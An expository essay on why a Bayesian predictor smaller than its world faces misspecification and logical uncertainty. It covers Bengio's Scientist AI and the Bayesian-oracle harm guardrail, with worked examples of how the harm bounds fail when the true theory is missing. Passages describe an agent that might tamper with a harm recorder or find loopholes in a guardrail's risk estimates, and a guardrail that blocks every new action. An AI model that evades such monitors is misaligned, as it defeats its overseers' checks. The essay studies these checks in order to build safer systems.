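# Non-realizability and logical uncertainty in a predictive world model smaller than its world

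## Why a system that only predicts still has to fit inside its world

A predictor is a system that returns probabilities for statements or observations and takes no other action. A weather service's forecasting program is a modest example. A more ambitious predictor would hold a probability distribution over theories of the whole world, update it by Bayes' rule as data arrive, and answer questions about anything. Some AI safety researchers think such a system would be safer to build than an agent because it would have no goals and few ways to pursue any. The mathematical guarantees for such a system usually assume that one of its theories is true and that its updates are exact. Both assumptions are hard to meet because a predictor on a real machine is a small part of the world its theories describe.

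### Predicting with a set of theories

For example, a predictor might have two theories of the weather in a town where each day is either rainy or dry. Under the dry theory, it rains on 20% of days; under the wet theory, it rains on 60%. Each theory starts with probability 1/2. These starting probabilities are the *prior*, and the theories with nonzero prior probability make up the *hypothesis class*. The predictor's probability of rain on the first day is the average of the two theories' probabilities, weighted by the prior: 1/2 × 0.2 + 1/2 × 0.6 = 0.4.

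Suppose it rains. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each theory by the probability of rain under that theory, which gives 0.1 for the dry theory and 0.3 for the wet one, then rescales the results to sum to one. The new weights, called the *posterior*, are 0.25 for the dry theory and 0.75 for the wet one. The predictor never has to pick a theory, because it uses these weights to average the two theories' forecasts for the second day, which gives 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.5.

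*Log loss* measures how bad a forecast was by taking minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, so if it rains, a forecast that gave rain a probability of 0.4 has a loss of about 1.32 bits, and one that gave it 0.5 has a loss of exactly 1 bit. A forecast made with certainty has zero loss if it comes true and infinite loss if it doesn't. Forecasting the true chance gives the lowest expected loss.

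Any other forecast has a higher log loss on average, and the *KL divergence* is the expected increase from predicting with one distribution when another is true. If the wet theory is right, the KL divergence is about 0.117 bits for the first day's forecast of 0.4 and about 0.029 bits for the second day's forecast of 0.5, so one rainy day has removed three quarters of the expected excess loss.

Deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio wants to build a predictor of this kind on a very large scale. He calls the design the Scientist AI and is developing it with colleagues at LawZero, a research organisation. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described its core as a neural network that takes in statements, each either true or false, and returns the probability of one statement given others. The training objective is minimised when the network gives the Bayesian answer. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere,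 Richardson et al., 2026) describes a generator that proposes hypotheses and a neutral estimator that judges how probable they are. The training data attach a source to each claim, so a web page claiming the Earth is flat is evidence that somebody wrote the claim, but not necessarily evidence about the Earth. Training also gives the system no feedback about the effects of its predictions on the world, so that it has no occasion to learn to prefer some outcomes over others.

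### Alexei and Emmy

Most of the literature on the difficulty of fitting a reasoner inside its own world is about agents. The standard survey is *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Garrabrant, both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It begins with two characters.

Alexei is playing a video game. He sees it only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game it might be. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but for each possible game, he knows what every sequence of button presses would do. He never needs to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

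Emmy is a robot who lives in the world she is trying to affect. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store an accurate, detailed model of it. She is made of the same stuff as everything around her, and her future decisions are facts about the world she is reasoning about.

Demski and Garrabrant call reasoners like Alexei "dualistic". Their main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI weighs every computable environment and is itself uncomputable. It is larger than anything it could be asked to learn about. Demski and Garrabrant think we understand Alexei fairly well and Emmy hardly at all.

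They sort Emmy's difficulties into four groups. Decision theory asks how she should choose when her choice is already part of the world. Robust delegation is about building a successor more capable than oneself and trusting it, and subsystem alignment is about keeping one's own parts from working against the whole. The remaining group, embedded world-models, asks how something small can represent something large that contains it. Demski and Garrabrant put seven problems in that group:

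- realizability, or "grain of truth" in game theory: the real world is missing from the hypothesis class;
- logical uncertainty: the reasoner has not worked out everything its own theories imply;
- high-level models, which describe the world in terms of tables and chairs;
- multi-level models: how to keep several descriptions of one world, at different levels of detail, and move between them;
- ontological crises: what to do when a better theory has no place for the objects in which the old model, or the old goal, was framed;
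- naturalized induction: learning about a world that includes the learner;
- anthropic reasoning: how to reason when there may be several copies of oneself.

If Emmy couldn't act, she would have no decision theory problems, but she would still have the world-model problems. Of these, only ontological crises involve goals, and even there the old model breaks down whether or not anyone had a goal. The basic argument about size doesn't depend on action. To model the world in every detail, Emmy would have to model herself in every detail, and that self-model would need to be as big as she is. The same is true of a machine in a basement that only prints probabilities.

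### The same problems without the choices

Three of the seven matter most for a predictor, and each has a definition that mentions only theories, data and probabilities.

*Realizability* is the assumption that the hypothesis class includes the process that generates the data and gives it positive prior probability. Statisticians call its failure misspecification. Suppose it rains on 90% of days in the town. Neither theory matches that rate, and more observations won't lead the predictor to the theory that does, because Bayes' rule only multiplies existing weights, and a weight of zero stays at zero.

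Demski and Garrabrant list several ways the predictor's beliefs can go wrong. The posterior may swing back and forth forever. The probabilities may be uncalibrated, meaning that statements rated 70% likely don't come true about 70% of the time. Estimates of averages and hidden quantities may be bad, and the predictor may get the causal structure wrong. Even then, its total log loss exceeds that of any theory in the class by at most minus the logarithm of that theory's prior probability. For the wet theory, with its prior of 1/2, the limit is one bit over any number of days, whatever the weather. So the predictor will do about as well as its best theory, though that theory may be poor.

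*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about what follows from things already known, which more computation could remove without any new data. The textbook example is a remote digit of pi, which the definition of pi already determines. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* suggests that a good reasoner should assign roughly 10% probability to the claim that the digit in position 10^100 is a 7, if it has noticed that the digits look evenly spread and has no other relevant information. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, describes the general case using software. A reasoner can have a program and understand the language it is written in, and still not know what the program outputs.

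This problem affects ordinary learning as well as mathematics. Suppose the two rain theories are detailed simulations of the atmosphere, each of which needs a year of machine time to compute tomorrow's chance of rain. Each simulation determines that chance, but the predictor can't compute it by tonight, when the forecast is due. It also can't learn from the rain when it arrives, because Bayes' rule reweights the theories using the probability of rain under each, and the predictor doesn't have those numbers. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, a theory can't gain or lose credit for an observation until somebody has worked out what it predicted. Standard probability theory avoids the issue by assuming *logical omniscience*, which means that whoever holds a belief already holds everything that follows from it.

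*Naturalized induction* is learning about a world that contains the learner, its sensors and its computation as physical parts. In the rain example the data were "rain" or "dry", but in a real town they would be voltages from a gauge on a roof, written to a disk. Even a theory that describes every particle in the world doesn't give a probability for the next entry on the disk until something specifies which physical events those entries are. Demski and Garrabrant mention one proposal, a "bridging hypothesis" that connects the reasoner's inputs to its picture of the universe, but they are not sure it is the right structure.

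The bridge can also break if the gauge clogs, heat from the computer warms it, or somebody unplugs the machine. A theory that leaves the predictor out describes a slightly different world, one where the predictor's chips draw no power and nobody reads its forecasts. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong, so no map of the finished road can be accurate. This problem arises because the map is part of the world and has readers, even though it has no goals and makes no choices. A published forecast can have the same problem.

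In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that predict their own actions together with their surroundings. They report that the predictions converge to the truth if the hypothesis class contains the actual universe with the agent inside it, and they treat meeting that condition as a central and non-trivial challenge. Their agents act, but the condition concerns the hypothesis class, so it is also relevant to a system that only predicts. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical LessWrong post, finds it philosophically difficult that a system could predict the world and yet be unable to model itself. The Scientist AI's designers, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), acknowledge in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that the predictor is part of the world and that this complicates the modelling, citing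 the *Embedded Agency* survey.

### From the truth to the posterior, and from the posterior to the output

To separate two sources of forecast error, we can follow Bengio and colleagues in distinguishing three distributions. P* is the true distribution, which generates the data. P_n is the exact posterior that Bayes' rule yields from a given prior and n observations, with unlimited computation. Q is the approximate posterior that a real system, with limited memory and computation, produces in place of P_n.

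P_n can differ from P* because the true theory is missing, there are too few data, or the prior was lopsided. Q differs from P_n because the machine ran out of time or memory, or its training stopped too early. Uncertainty about P_n is logical uncertainty. The prior and the data already determine P_n, just as the definition of pi determines its digits, so a system that is unsure what P_n is lacks only the computation to work it out.

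To see what more computation buys, let d be the difference between two probabilities for the same statement (or, for a whole set of statements, the largest such difference). This d obeys the triangle inequality: the direct route between two points is never longer than a detour through a third. Applying it twice bounds the total error from both sides:

d(P*, P_n) − d(P_n, Q) ≤ d(P*, Q) ≤ d(P*, P_n) + d(P_n, Q)

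If computation grows without limit while the prior and the data stay fixed, d(P_n, Q) shrinks to zero, provided the approximation method is sound. Both bounds in the inequality then converge to d(P*, P_n), so the total error does too. That limit is zero only if P_n is already correct.

In the town where it rains on 90% of days, a long record puts nearly all the posterior weight on the wet theory, so P_n forecasts about 0.6. If a hurried approximation outputs 0.5, its error is 0.4, made up of 0.3 between P* and P_n and 0.1 between P_n and Q. A faster computer removes the 0.1 and leaves the 0.3. If the approximation had happened to output 0.7, its error would have been only 0.2, and the faster computer would have made the forecast worse by moving it to 0.6. A longer record doesn't remove the 0.3 either, because no theory in the class gives rain a 90% chance. More data do help when the class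 contains the true theory and the record is short. In a town where the wet theory is right, the forecast of 0.5 after one rainy day is off by 0.1, and further days will reduce that error.

(KL divergence would not do for this argument, since it violates the triangle inequality. From a true chance of 0.9 to a forecast of 0.5 it is about 0.53 bits, while the two legs of the detour through 0.6 come to about 0.33 and 0.03.)

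Of these errors, Bengio and colleagues say their approach addresses the gap between Q and P_n, which shrinks with more computation, not more data. They state their safety results relative to P_n and leave open the separate question of whether P_n identifies the real hazards.

A system smaller than its world will make errors whichever hypothesis class its designer chooses, but the choice partly determines how much of the error falls in d(P*, P_n) and how much in d(P_n, Q). If the class contains only theories small enough for the machine to run, Q can match P_n very closely, but the class will almost certainly omit the true process. If the class contains every program that anyone could write, it might include the true process without the machine being able to work out what that process implies. Demski and Garrabrant describe this second situation, in which a reasoner smaller than its world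 might have the true physics and the initial conditions and still infer their consequences only very roughly.

### Do the problems persist unchanged?

This suggests that the embedded world-model problems persist unchanged in a pure predictor. The restated definitions support this, since none of them requires the system to make a choice. But they don't settle it, because the same problem can do much less damage when nothing acts on the system's predictions.

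Some of what Demski and Garrabrant report suggests that non-realizability does less damage to a system that only predicts than to one that also acts. AIXI's predictions have bounded loss relative to every computable predictor, even without assuming realizability, but all the optimality results they know of for AIXI's actions do assume it. They also describe how an agent that wrongly judges an option to be bad may never try it, and so never get the feedback that would correct the mistake. A predictor that learns from a fixed set of records can't lose evidence in this way.

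However, a small total loss guarantees good predictions only across all the questions taken together, and people may care about just a few of them. Someone who asks whether a particular reactor design is safe needs the probability for that design to be about right. A predictor could get that probability badly wrong and still have an excellent score if it did well on a million other questions about the weather.

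## A bound on harm that needs the true theory to be among the candidates

A guarantee about a particular question, such as whether a reactor design is safe, has to limit the error in a single probability. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues derive such limits in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). In their setting, an agent proposes actions and a Bayesian predictor (the "oracle") estimates how likely each one is to cause harm. A *guardrail* then blocks any action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. Each action is checked as it comes up because nobody can test a system in every possible situation beforehand.

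Harm here can be any event that either happens or doesn't. The developers don't have to write down a definition, but they do need a source of data that carries information about harm. The paper leaves building that source to future work. Nobody knows the true probability of harm, because nobody knows the true theory. The aim is to find a number that the predictor can compute and that is very probably at least as high as the true probability.

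### The committee

Bengio and colleagues introduce the idea with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the available data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. If a guardrail uses the committee's highest estimate of the chance of harm, it can't underestimate the risk, because the correct member's estimate is no higher than that. Averaging the estimates can underestimate it. For example, if nine members put the chance of harm at 1% and the tenth puts it at 90%, the average is 9.9%, and a guardrail with a threshold of 10% lets the action through even if the tenth member is right.

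If we rely on the highest estimate of harm from any candidate theory, one alarming theory can rule out every action. Theories differ in how well they fit the data, so the paper's bounds use the posterior to exclude an alarming theory once it becomes implausible enough. But the argument only works if the true theory is among the candidates. If it isn't, even the highest estimate may be too low.

### Independent observations

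The easier of the paper's two cases assumes that the observations are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), like repeated draws from one urn with replacement. It also assumes that the hypothesis class is countable, that no two theories in it are the same distribution, and that the true theory has positive prior probability. Then, with probability one, the posterior converges to the true theory, so after some number N of observations the true theory always has the highest posterior probability.

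The rain example shows why. Suppose the wet theory (60% rain) is true and the dry theory (20%) is its only rival. Each day's weather changes the log-odds between them, and the average change per day is the KL divergence from the wet theory to the dry one, about 0.55 bits in favour of the truth. Starting from even odds, 20 days give about 11 bits on average, or odds of roughly 2,000 to 1. The general proof uses a 1949 theorem by Joseph Doob. If somebody draws the truth at random from the prior, the posterior converges to it, except perhaps for a set of truths with total prior probability zero. In a countable class, a theory with positive prior can't belong to such a set. (This step fails for uncountable classes.)

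To get from here to a bound on harm, take a proposed action and multiply each theory's posterior by the probability of harm under that theory. Call the theory with the largest product the cautious theory. Write w* and h* for the true theory's posterior and harm probability, and w′ and h′ for the cautious theory's. Once the truth has the highest posterior,

w* × h′ ≥ w′ × h′ ≥ w* × h*

The left inequality holds because no posterior is larger than w*, and the right one holds because no product is larger than the cautious theory's. Dividing by w* gives h′ ≥ h*, so the cautious theory's figure for harm is at least as high as the true one.

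For example, if the truth has posterior 0.6 and harm probability 0.3, and a rival has 0.4 and 0.5, the products are 0.18 and 0.20. The guardrail uses the rival's harm probability of 0.5, which is above the true 0.3. Earlier, the truth might have had posterior 0.1 and harm probability 0.5, against a rival with 0.9 and 0.1. The products would then be 0.05 and 0.09, and the guardrail would use 0.1 when the true harm probability was 0.5. The theorem guarantees that such underestimates stop after N observations, but it doesn't give a value for N.

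### Observations that depend on one another

An agent's data aren't i.i.d., because what it does now affects what it sees later. Without the i.i.d. assumption, the true theory may never get the highest posterior. Bengio and colleagues give an example with two theories whose predictions differ only for the first observation. Suppose the true theory has prior 0.1 and gives that observation a 5% chance of being a 1, while the rival gives it a 100% chance. If the observation is a 1, the true theory's posterior drops to about 0.0055 and stays there forever, because the two theories make the same predictions from then on.

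So they prove the weaker claim that the true theory's posterior probably never falls very far below its prior. The proof uses W, which is 1 divided by this posterior, so W is large when the posterior is small. If the true theory generates the data, the expected value of W never increases, which makes W a *supermartingale*.

We can check this in the town with two theories. Suppose the wet theory is true and has prior 1/2, so W starts at 2. With probability 0.6 it rains, the wet theory's posterior rises to 3/4, and W falls to 4/3. With probability 0.4 it stays dry, the posterior falls to 1/3, and W rises to 3. The expected value of W is therefore 0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 3 = 2, its starting value.

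The general argument is nearly as short. Let p(z) be the probability that the true theory gave to an observation z, and m(z) the probability that the predictor gave it by averaging over all its theories. Bayes' rule multiplies the truth's posterior by p(z)/m(z), so it multiplies W by m(z)/p(z). Since z occurs with probability p(z), the expected multiplier is the sum of p(z) × m(z)/p(z), which is just the sum of m(z). That sum is at most 1. (It is below 1 if the predictor gave some probability to observations that the truth rules out.)

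*Ville's inequality*, from 1939, then limits the chance that W ever gets large. A supermartingale that can't go negative has at most a 1 in k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a stock whose expected price never rises. If the stock had more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying by 20, an investor could make money on average by buying it and selling if it did, which contradicts the assumption.

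Suppose the truth has prior 0.1, and we accept a failure probability δ of 0.05. W starts at 10 and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 200. So with probability at least 95%, the truth's posterior always stays at or above 0.005. In general, the floor is δ times the prior (Proposition 4.2). The example with one disputed observation shows that the floor can't be much higher, because the posterior in that example settles at 0.0055.

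### Two bounds on harm

If the truth's posterior is at least 0.005, the truth can't have a high harm probability without also having a noticeable product of posterior and harm. This gives what the paper calls the weak bound (Proposition 4.3). With probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

true probability of harm ≤ (largest product of posterior and harm probability) / (δ × prior of the truth)

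Suppose the class has ten theories with prior 0.1 each, one of which is true. After some data, four of the theories have almost all the posterior probability.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.001 | 0.00097 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| C | 0.007 | 0.2 | 0.0014 |
| D | 0.003 | 0.6 | 0.0018 |

Theory B has the largest product, so the weak bound is 0.002/0.005 = 0.4, far above the posterior average of about 0.006. Even so, the example is favorable to the bound, because the leading theory, A, gives harm a probability of just one in a thousand. If A gave it one in a hundred, A's product would be 0.0097 and the bound would be 1.94, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

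The stronger bound is the highest harm probability among a set of plausible theories. To construct the set, we rank the theories by posterior and choose a small number α. A theory is in the set if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. That combined posterior never exceeds 1, so the set includes every theory with a posterior of at least α. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory is in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ (Proposition 4.4). The highest harm probability in the set is then an upper bound on the true harm probability (Proposition 4.5). With α = 0.004, the set in the example contains A, B and C. It excludes D because D's posterior of 0.003 is less than 0.004 times the combined posterior of 1. The bound is C's harm probability of 0.2, which is half the weak bound.

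This set comes from earlier work on imitation. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a learner that copies a human demonstrator. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives to that action, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) applies the idea to agents that developers train to stay close to an imitation of a trusted human. It argues against using the full posterior average, because an optimiser can exploit strange possibilities that the imitator wasn't confident enough to exclude. The cautious version may need human help indefinitely.

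### Taking the truth out

Every step since the committee has used the true theory's posterior. If the true theory isn't in the hypothesis class, its prior is zero, so the weak bound divides by zero and no positive α is small enough for the plausible set to include the true theory.

Omitting the true theory can undermine the bound in practice as well as in the proof. Suppose workers have filled a pressure tank thousands of times, always to 10 bar or less, and it has never burst. The tank has a flaw and will burst above 12 bar. The predictor has two theories with equal priors. According to the *sound* theory, each fill has a one in a million chance of bursting the tank, whatever the pressure. According to the *fragile* theory, each fill above 5 bar has a 1% chance of bursting it. After 5,000 fills between 5 and 10 bar without a burst, the fragile theory has a posterior of around 10^-22.

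Now the agent proposes filling the tank to 15 bar, which is almost certain to burst it. The estimated risk is one in a million under both the posterior average and the plausible set, which by now contains only the sound theory. Even the highest estimate from any theory in the class, regardless of its posterior weight, is only 1%.

With the missing theory put back, there are three theories with equal priors. If the *flawed* theory agrees with the sound one up to 12 bar, the two fit the record equally well, and each ends with a posterior of about 1/2. The posterior average is now about 0.5, and the plausible set contains a theory under which the tank will burst, so either guardrail blocks the action. The record and the updating are the same in both cases. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio put confidently wrong predictions of harm among the things we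 can't risk from a superintelligent AI. This predictor makes that kind of mistake when the flawed theory is missing.

Bengio and colleagues discuss the case where the true theory is not among the candidates. They remark that, in practice, the i.i.d. convergence result still applies if we replace the true theory with the set of candidate theories that have minimum relative entropy (KL divergence) to it. The posterior probability of that set goes to 1. This result describes where the posterior converges, but it does not extend the harm bound to this case.

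In the tank example, the sound theory has a relative entropy of zero on fills up to 10 bar, so no theory could fit those observations better. But relative entropy compares distributions over observations, and nobody has observed a fill to 15 bar. The inequality w′ × h′ ≥ w* × h* held because the truth was one of the candidates for the largest product. If we substitute the closest theory for the truth, the same algebra shows only that the cautious theory's harm probability is at least the closest theory's, which is one in a million for the tank.

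A theory can also score well while underestimating harm that does appear in the data, because relative entropy is an average. Suppose an accident occurs in one observation in a thousand, and a theory puts it at one in a million. This error adds only about 0.0085 bits per observation to the theory's relative entropy. If the theory also describes something harmless, such as the outdoor temperature, more accurately, and this lowers its relative entropy by a hundredth of a bit per observation, it can score better than a theory that has the accident rate right.

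The closest theory may not be unique. Bengio and colleagues consider a fair coin and a predictor with only two theories, one that the coin is biased towards heads and one that it is equally biased towards tails. The log-odds between the theories follow a random walk, so each theory's posterior comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often. If an action is dangerous under only one of the theories, a guardrail that relies on the posterior will keep switching between allowing and blocking it.

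Cohen and colleagues name two main weaknesses in their results, the choice of α and the assumption that the class includes the truth. They say this assumption is infeasible in many contexts, but suggest that if the best available approximation of the demonstrator rarely produces some bad event, the imitator plausibly won't produce it often either. That hope is reasonable, but it depends on the best approximation being accurate about the bad event in particular.

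The true theory can also lose posterior probability because harm enters the data through a physical recording process, which can break. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory of when harm occurs with a theory of when harm is recorded. While the recorder works, the two theories make the same predictions, so their relative posterior doesn't change. Once it fails, the data match the theory of recorded harm, and the theory of actual harm loses posterior probability, perhaps dramatically. If α is small enough, both theories are very likely to be in the plausible set until the first failure. The guardrail then has a chance to block the first attempt to tamper with the recorder, provided that tampering counts as harm under the theory of actual harm. Averaging over the theories would help less, because nothing makes the theory of actual harm outweigh its rival.

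### Putting everything in

An obvious response is to make the hypothesis class so large that it must contain the truth. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) point to a countable class that covers, roughly, every random process a program can approximate. They think it is innocuous to assume that a class this large contains the truth, though they can't ensure that the posterior can be computed. A standard prior for such a class weights each program in proportion to 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits. The 2026 Scientist AI design from Bengio and colleagues also assumes a class that contains the truth, with a prior that strongly favours short descriptions.

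But then the true theory has a tiny prior, and the bounds depend on that prior. Suppose the true theory is 100 bits long, which is generously short because 100 bits is only about a dozen characters of text. Its prior is then 2^-100, or about 8 × 10^-31. With δ = 0.05, the weak bound divides by about 4 × 10^-32. The bound is vacuous unless it is below 1, which requires any theory that gives the action a 10% chance of harm to have a posterior below about 4 × 10^-31. For a bound of 1%, that posterior must be below 4 × 10^-33. The plausible set requires an α below 4 × 10^-32, which lets in theories that almost anyone would call absurd.

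The same prior weakens the guarantee for ordinary prediction much less, since it limits the extra log loss to 100 bits but multiplies the harm bound by 2^100. Cohen and colleagues describe the same contrast. Errors in Bayesian prediction grow with the logarithm of 1/prior, while errors in their imitation learner grow with powers of 1/prior. Their bound on how often the learner asks for help grows with the fourth power of 1/prior once they choose α properly.

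They also suggest a partial remedy, which is to let the learner watch the demonstrator for a while and then treat the posterior at that point as a new prior. If half the theories confidently predict one action and half another, a single observation can nearly double the true theory's posterior probability, and a modest number of such observations would raise it to a useful size.

This doesn't help with theories that agree about all the data so far, and those may be the ones that matter for safety. Suppose the law "tanks like this hold" has a short description, and each exception takes another 50 bits to describe. The theory that this tank is flawed adds a real exception to the law. For any harmless action that nobody has tried, another theory adds an imaginary exception under which that action causes a disaster. None of these exceptions has come up in the data, so the posterior of each longer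 theory stays at 2^-50 (about 10^-15) times that of the plain law, however long the record gets.

If α is well above 10^-15, the plausible set excludes both the real exception and the imaginary ones. If α is well below it, the set includes them all, and the guardrail blocks every new action that has an exception of this length. No value of α separates the real exception from the imaginary ones, because neither the data nor the prior distinguishes them. A larger class can therefore include the true theory, but the bound becomes too loose to permit anything new unless further information distinguishes the exceptions.

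Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem, because some simple theories may imply that harmless actions are harmful and still be consistent with an arbitrarily large dataset. They think one plausible approach is to have a mentor demonstrate safe behaviour, as in Cohen and Hutter's work. Cohen and Hutter's agent plans for the worst case among its most probable world-models, and hands control to the mentor when it estimates that the mentor could do sufficiently better. In the long run it does at least about as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help goes to zero. The mentor supplies the missing information by trying actions. A predictor that takes no actions could learn from the results, but it would still need someone else to try the actions.

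### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues test their guardrails in a small simulated game. An agent repeatedly chooses one of ten levers. Each lever has its own known list of ten random bits, and all levers share one hidden list of ten bits. A lever's average reward is the number of positions where its list and the hidden list both have a 1, and each reward varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts with equal probability on all 2^10 = 1,024 possible hidden lists, updates after each reward, and favours levers with higher expected rewards.

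If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The limit is roughly the best lever's average reward, so seeking reward leads the agent towards danger. This imitates situations where a user's profit conflicts with safety. An episode also ends after 25 turns or if the guardrail rejects every lever.

They ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails and several thresholds. The first guardrail uses the posterior average, the second uses the maximum over the plausible set, and the third uses the cautious theory from the i.i.d. result, whose assumptions don't hold in this game. The fourth uses the true probability of harm, which a real guardrail wouldn't know.

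The cheating guardrail had almost no deaths when the threshold was low enough. Deaths were common at a threshold of 0.1, as expected, since 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk give a 93% chance of death. The posterior average had no deaths at low thresholds but many at higher ones, and it generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.

Results for the plausible set depended heavily on α. It rejected few actions when α was close to 1, and deaths were frequent. With α close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so the agent was safe but earned very little reward. In between, it performed roughly like the posterior average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, and sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward. The i.i.d. guardrail was about as conservative as the plausible set with a low α.

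Another 10,000 episodes, with random choices and no rejections or deaths, tested how tight the bound is. The bound guarantees that the estimate is at least the true harm probability with a frequency of at least 1 − α/prior. The true theory's prior here is 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee needs an α of about 0.00005, and at an α of 0.001 or more the guaranteed frequency falls below zero. For larger α, the estimates were high enough much more often than guaranteed, mostly because of the less dangerous actions. When an action had a true harm probability of 0.5, the estimate was usually too low at large α.

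The posterior average's good performance doesn't show that caution is unnecessary. The game draws the hidden list from exactly the distribution that the agent uses as its prior, so the average is the right probability given what the agent knows. Few real problems come with a prior like that. The truth is also always one of the 1,024 candidates, and the posterior is exact. The experiment therefore measures how much the agent loses by being cautious when the assumptions about the class hold, and doesn't test what happens when they fail.

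### From the exact posterior to a working guardrail

Several of the paper's other open problems are about computation. Bengio and colleagues expect that a neural network could learn to output posterior probabilities directly, perhaps helped by random sampling methods. They warn that the plausible set is much harder to approximate than the posterior. In the bandit example, where α is 0.00005, a theory at the edge of the set would turn up about once in 20,000 samples from the posterior, and it may be the one that predicts harm. The guardrail also has to search for the plausible theory that predicts the highest probability of harm each time the agent proposes an action, and the agent has to wait for the result.

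A complete theory of the data may be too large to use in any of these calculations. Bengio and colleagues suggest bounds that need only partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell before a risky decision about what might go wrong. Using these bounds would save computation, and Bengio and colleagues say it might also remove the need for a prior that gives positive weight to one model that is correct about everything.

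Defining harm is also difficult, since people will want to state safety rules in ordinary language, which is ambiguous. The paper proposes treating a sentence as a random variable with a probability distribution over its possible formal meanings, so that the ambiguity becomes part of the predictor's uncertainty.

Finally, all the bounds assume the exact posterior P_n, but a real guardrail would have to use an approximation Q. Suppose theory C in the table is true, and Q gives it a posterior of 0.003 instead of 0.007, with the difference going to A. C then drops out of the plausible set, and the reported bound falls from 0.2 to 0.1, half the true risk, even though no probability has changed by more than 0.004 and Q is an excellent approximation by most measures. Such errors needn't be random. Bengio and colleagues point out that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs, and ask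 how to ensure that the agent proposing the actions hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimates.

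## What a posterior does when every theory is wrong

In the last section's example of a fair coin, the predictor had only two theories, equally biased in opposite directions. Let the chance of heads be 2/3 under the *heads theory* and 1/3 under the *tails theory*, and let each theory start with probability 1/2. The predictor almost never stays undecided between them, even though they are equally wrong.

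Each head is twice as likely under the heads theory as under the tails theory, so it doubles the odds in favour of the heads theory, and each tail halves them. The odds are 2 to the power of (heads minus tails), and their logarithm is a random walk that moves up or down by ln 2, about 0.69, with every toss. After 10,000 tosses, the standard deviation of heads minus tails is 100. A lead of that size gives odds of 2^100, or about 10^30 to 1, in favour of a false theory. The odds end up milder than 100 to 1 in only about 6% of runs this long.

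The theory with the most posterior probability also keeps changing, because the random walk always returns to zero eventually. Demski and Garrabrant warn about this endless oscillation.

The data make the forecasts worse. Before the first toss, the predictor averages the two theories' probabilities of heads, 1/3 and 2/3, and forecasts 1/2, which is exactly right. Once heads lead by seven, the theory that favors heads has a posterior above 0.99 and the forecast is about 0.664. As long as one theory dominates, the expected excess log loss is about 0.059 nats a toss. (A nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) The excess would be zero if the predictor ignored every toss and kept forecasting 1/2.

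### Theories that are almost equally wrong

Evolutionary biologists ran into this problem when using Bayes' rule to reconstruct the family trees of species from DNA. Their programs often report a posterior of nearly 100% for a tree, even when analyses of the same data under different assumptions support contradictory trees. Yang and Zhu (2018) looked for the cause in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*. Their simplest case was a fair coin, with theories that put the chance of heads at 0.4 and 0.6. A given theory's posterior fell between 0.01 and 0.99 in 27% of datasets with 1,000 tosses, 8.8% of those with 10,000, and 0.88% of those with a million.

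Exact ties between theories must be rare, so the case where one theory is slightly better matters more. Yang and Zhu replaced 0.4 with 0.42, which is closer to the truth than 0.6. On average, each toss then moves the log-odds about 0.0074 nats towards the better theory, but a single toss moves them about 0.36 nats one way or the other. Over 1,000 tosses, the average movement totals 7.4 nats, while the random variation has a standard deviation of 11.5. As a result, the worse theory gets a posterior above 0.99 in 14.8% of datasets.

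The posterior eventually favors the better theory, because the average movement grows in proportion to the number of tosses and the random variation only with its square root. But the chance of such strong support for the worse theory stays above 1% at every record length from 36 to 11,611 tosses. Yang and Zhu write that the method becomes "overconfident before it becomes reliable". This doesn't happen when both theories err in the same direction, as 0.4 and 0.42 do.

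When biologists infer a species tree, every candidate uses the same simplified model of how DNA changes, so all the candidates are wrong by nearly the same amount. Yang and Zhu simulated DNA from a tree of four species with a very short internal branch, then analysed it with a model that ignored differences in how fast parts of the sequence change. With 10,000 DNA sites, the true tree got a posterior below 1% in 25% of datasets, and a single wrong tree got more than 99% in 16.6%. A predictor of the whole world could fail the same way if its theories shared one mistaken simplification and differed mainly in their answers to the question being asked.

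Adding the fair coin to the class would solve the coin problem, and biologists have tried the equivalent for trees, but this fix requires already knowing which theory is missing.

### Convergence to the closest theory

The coin and the trees are instances of a general result. In 1966 the statistician R. H. Berk showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on the theories with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, give an approximate formula that also covers many cases where observations depend on one another. Up to a constant factor,

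posterior of a theory after n observations ≈ prior × exp(−n × (d − d*))

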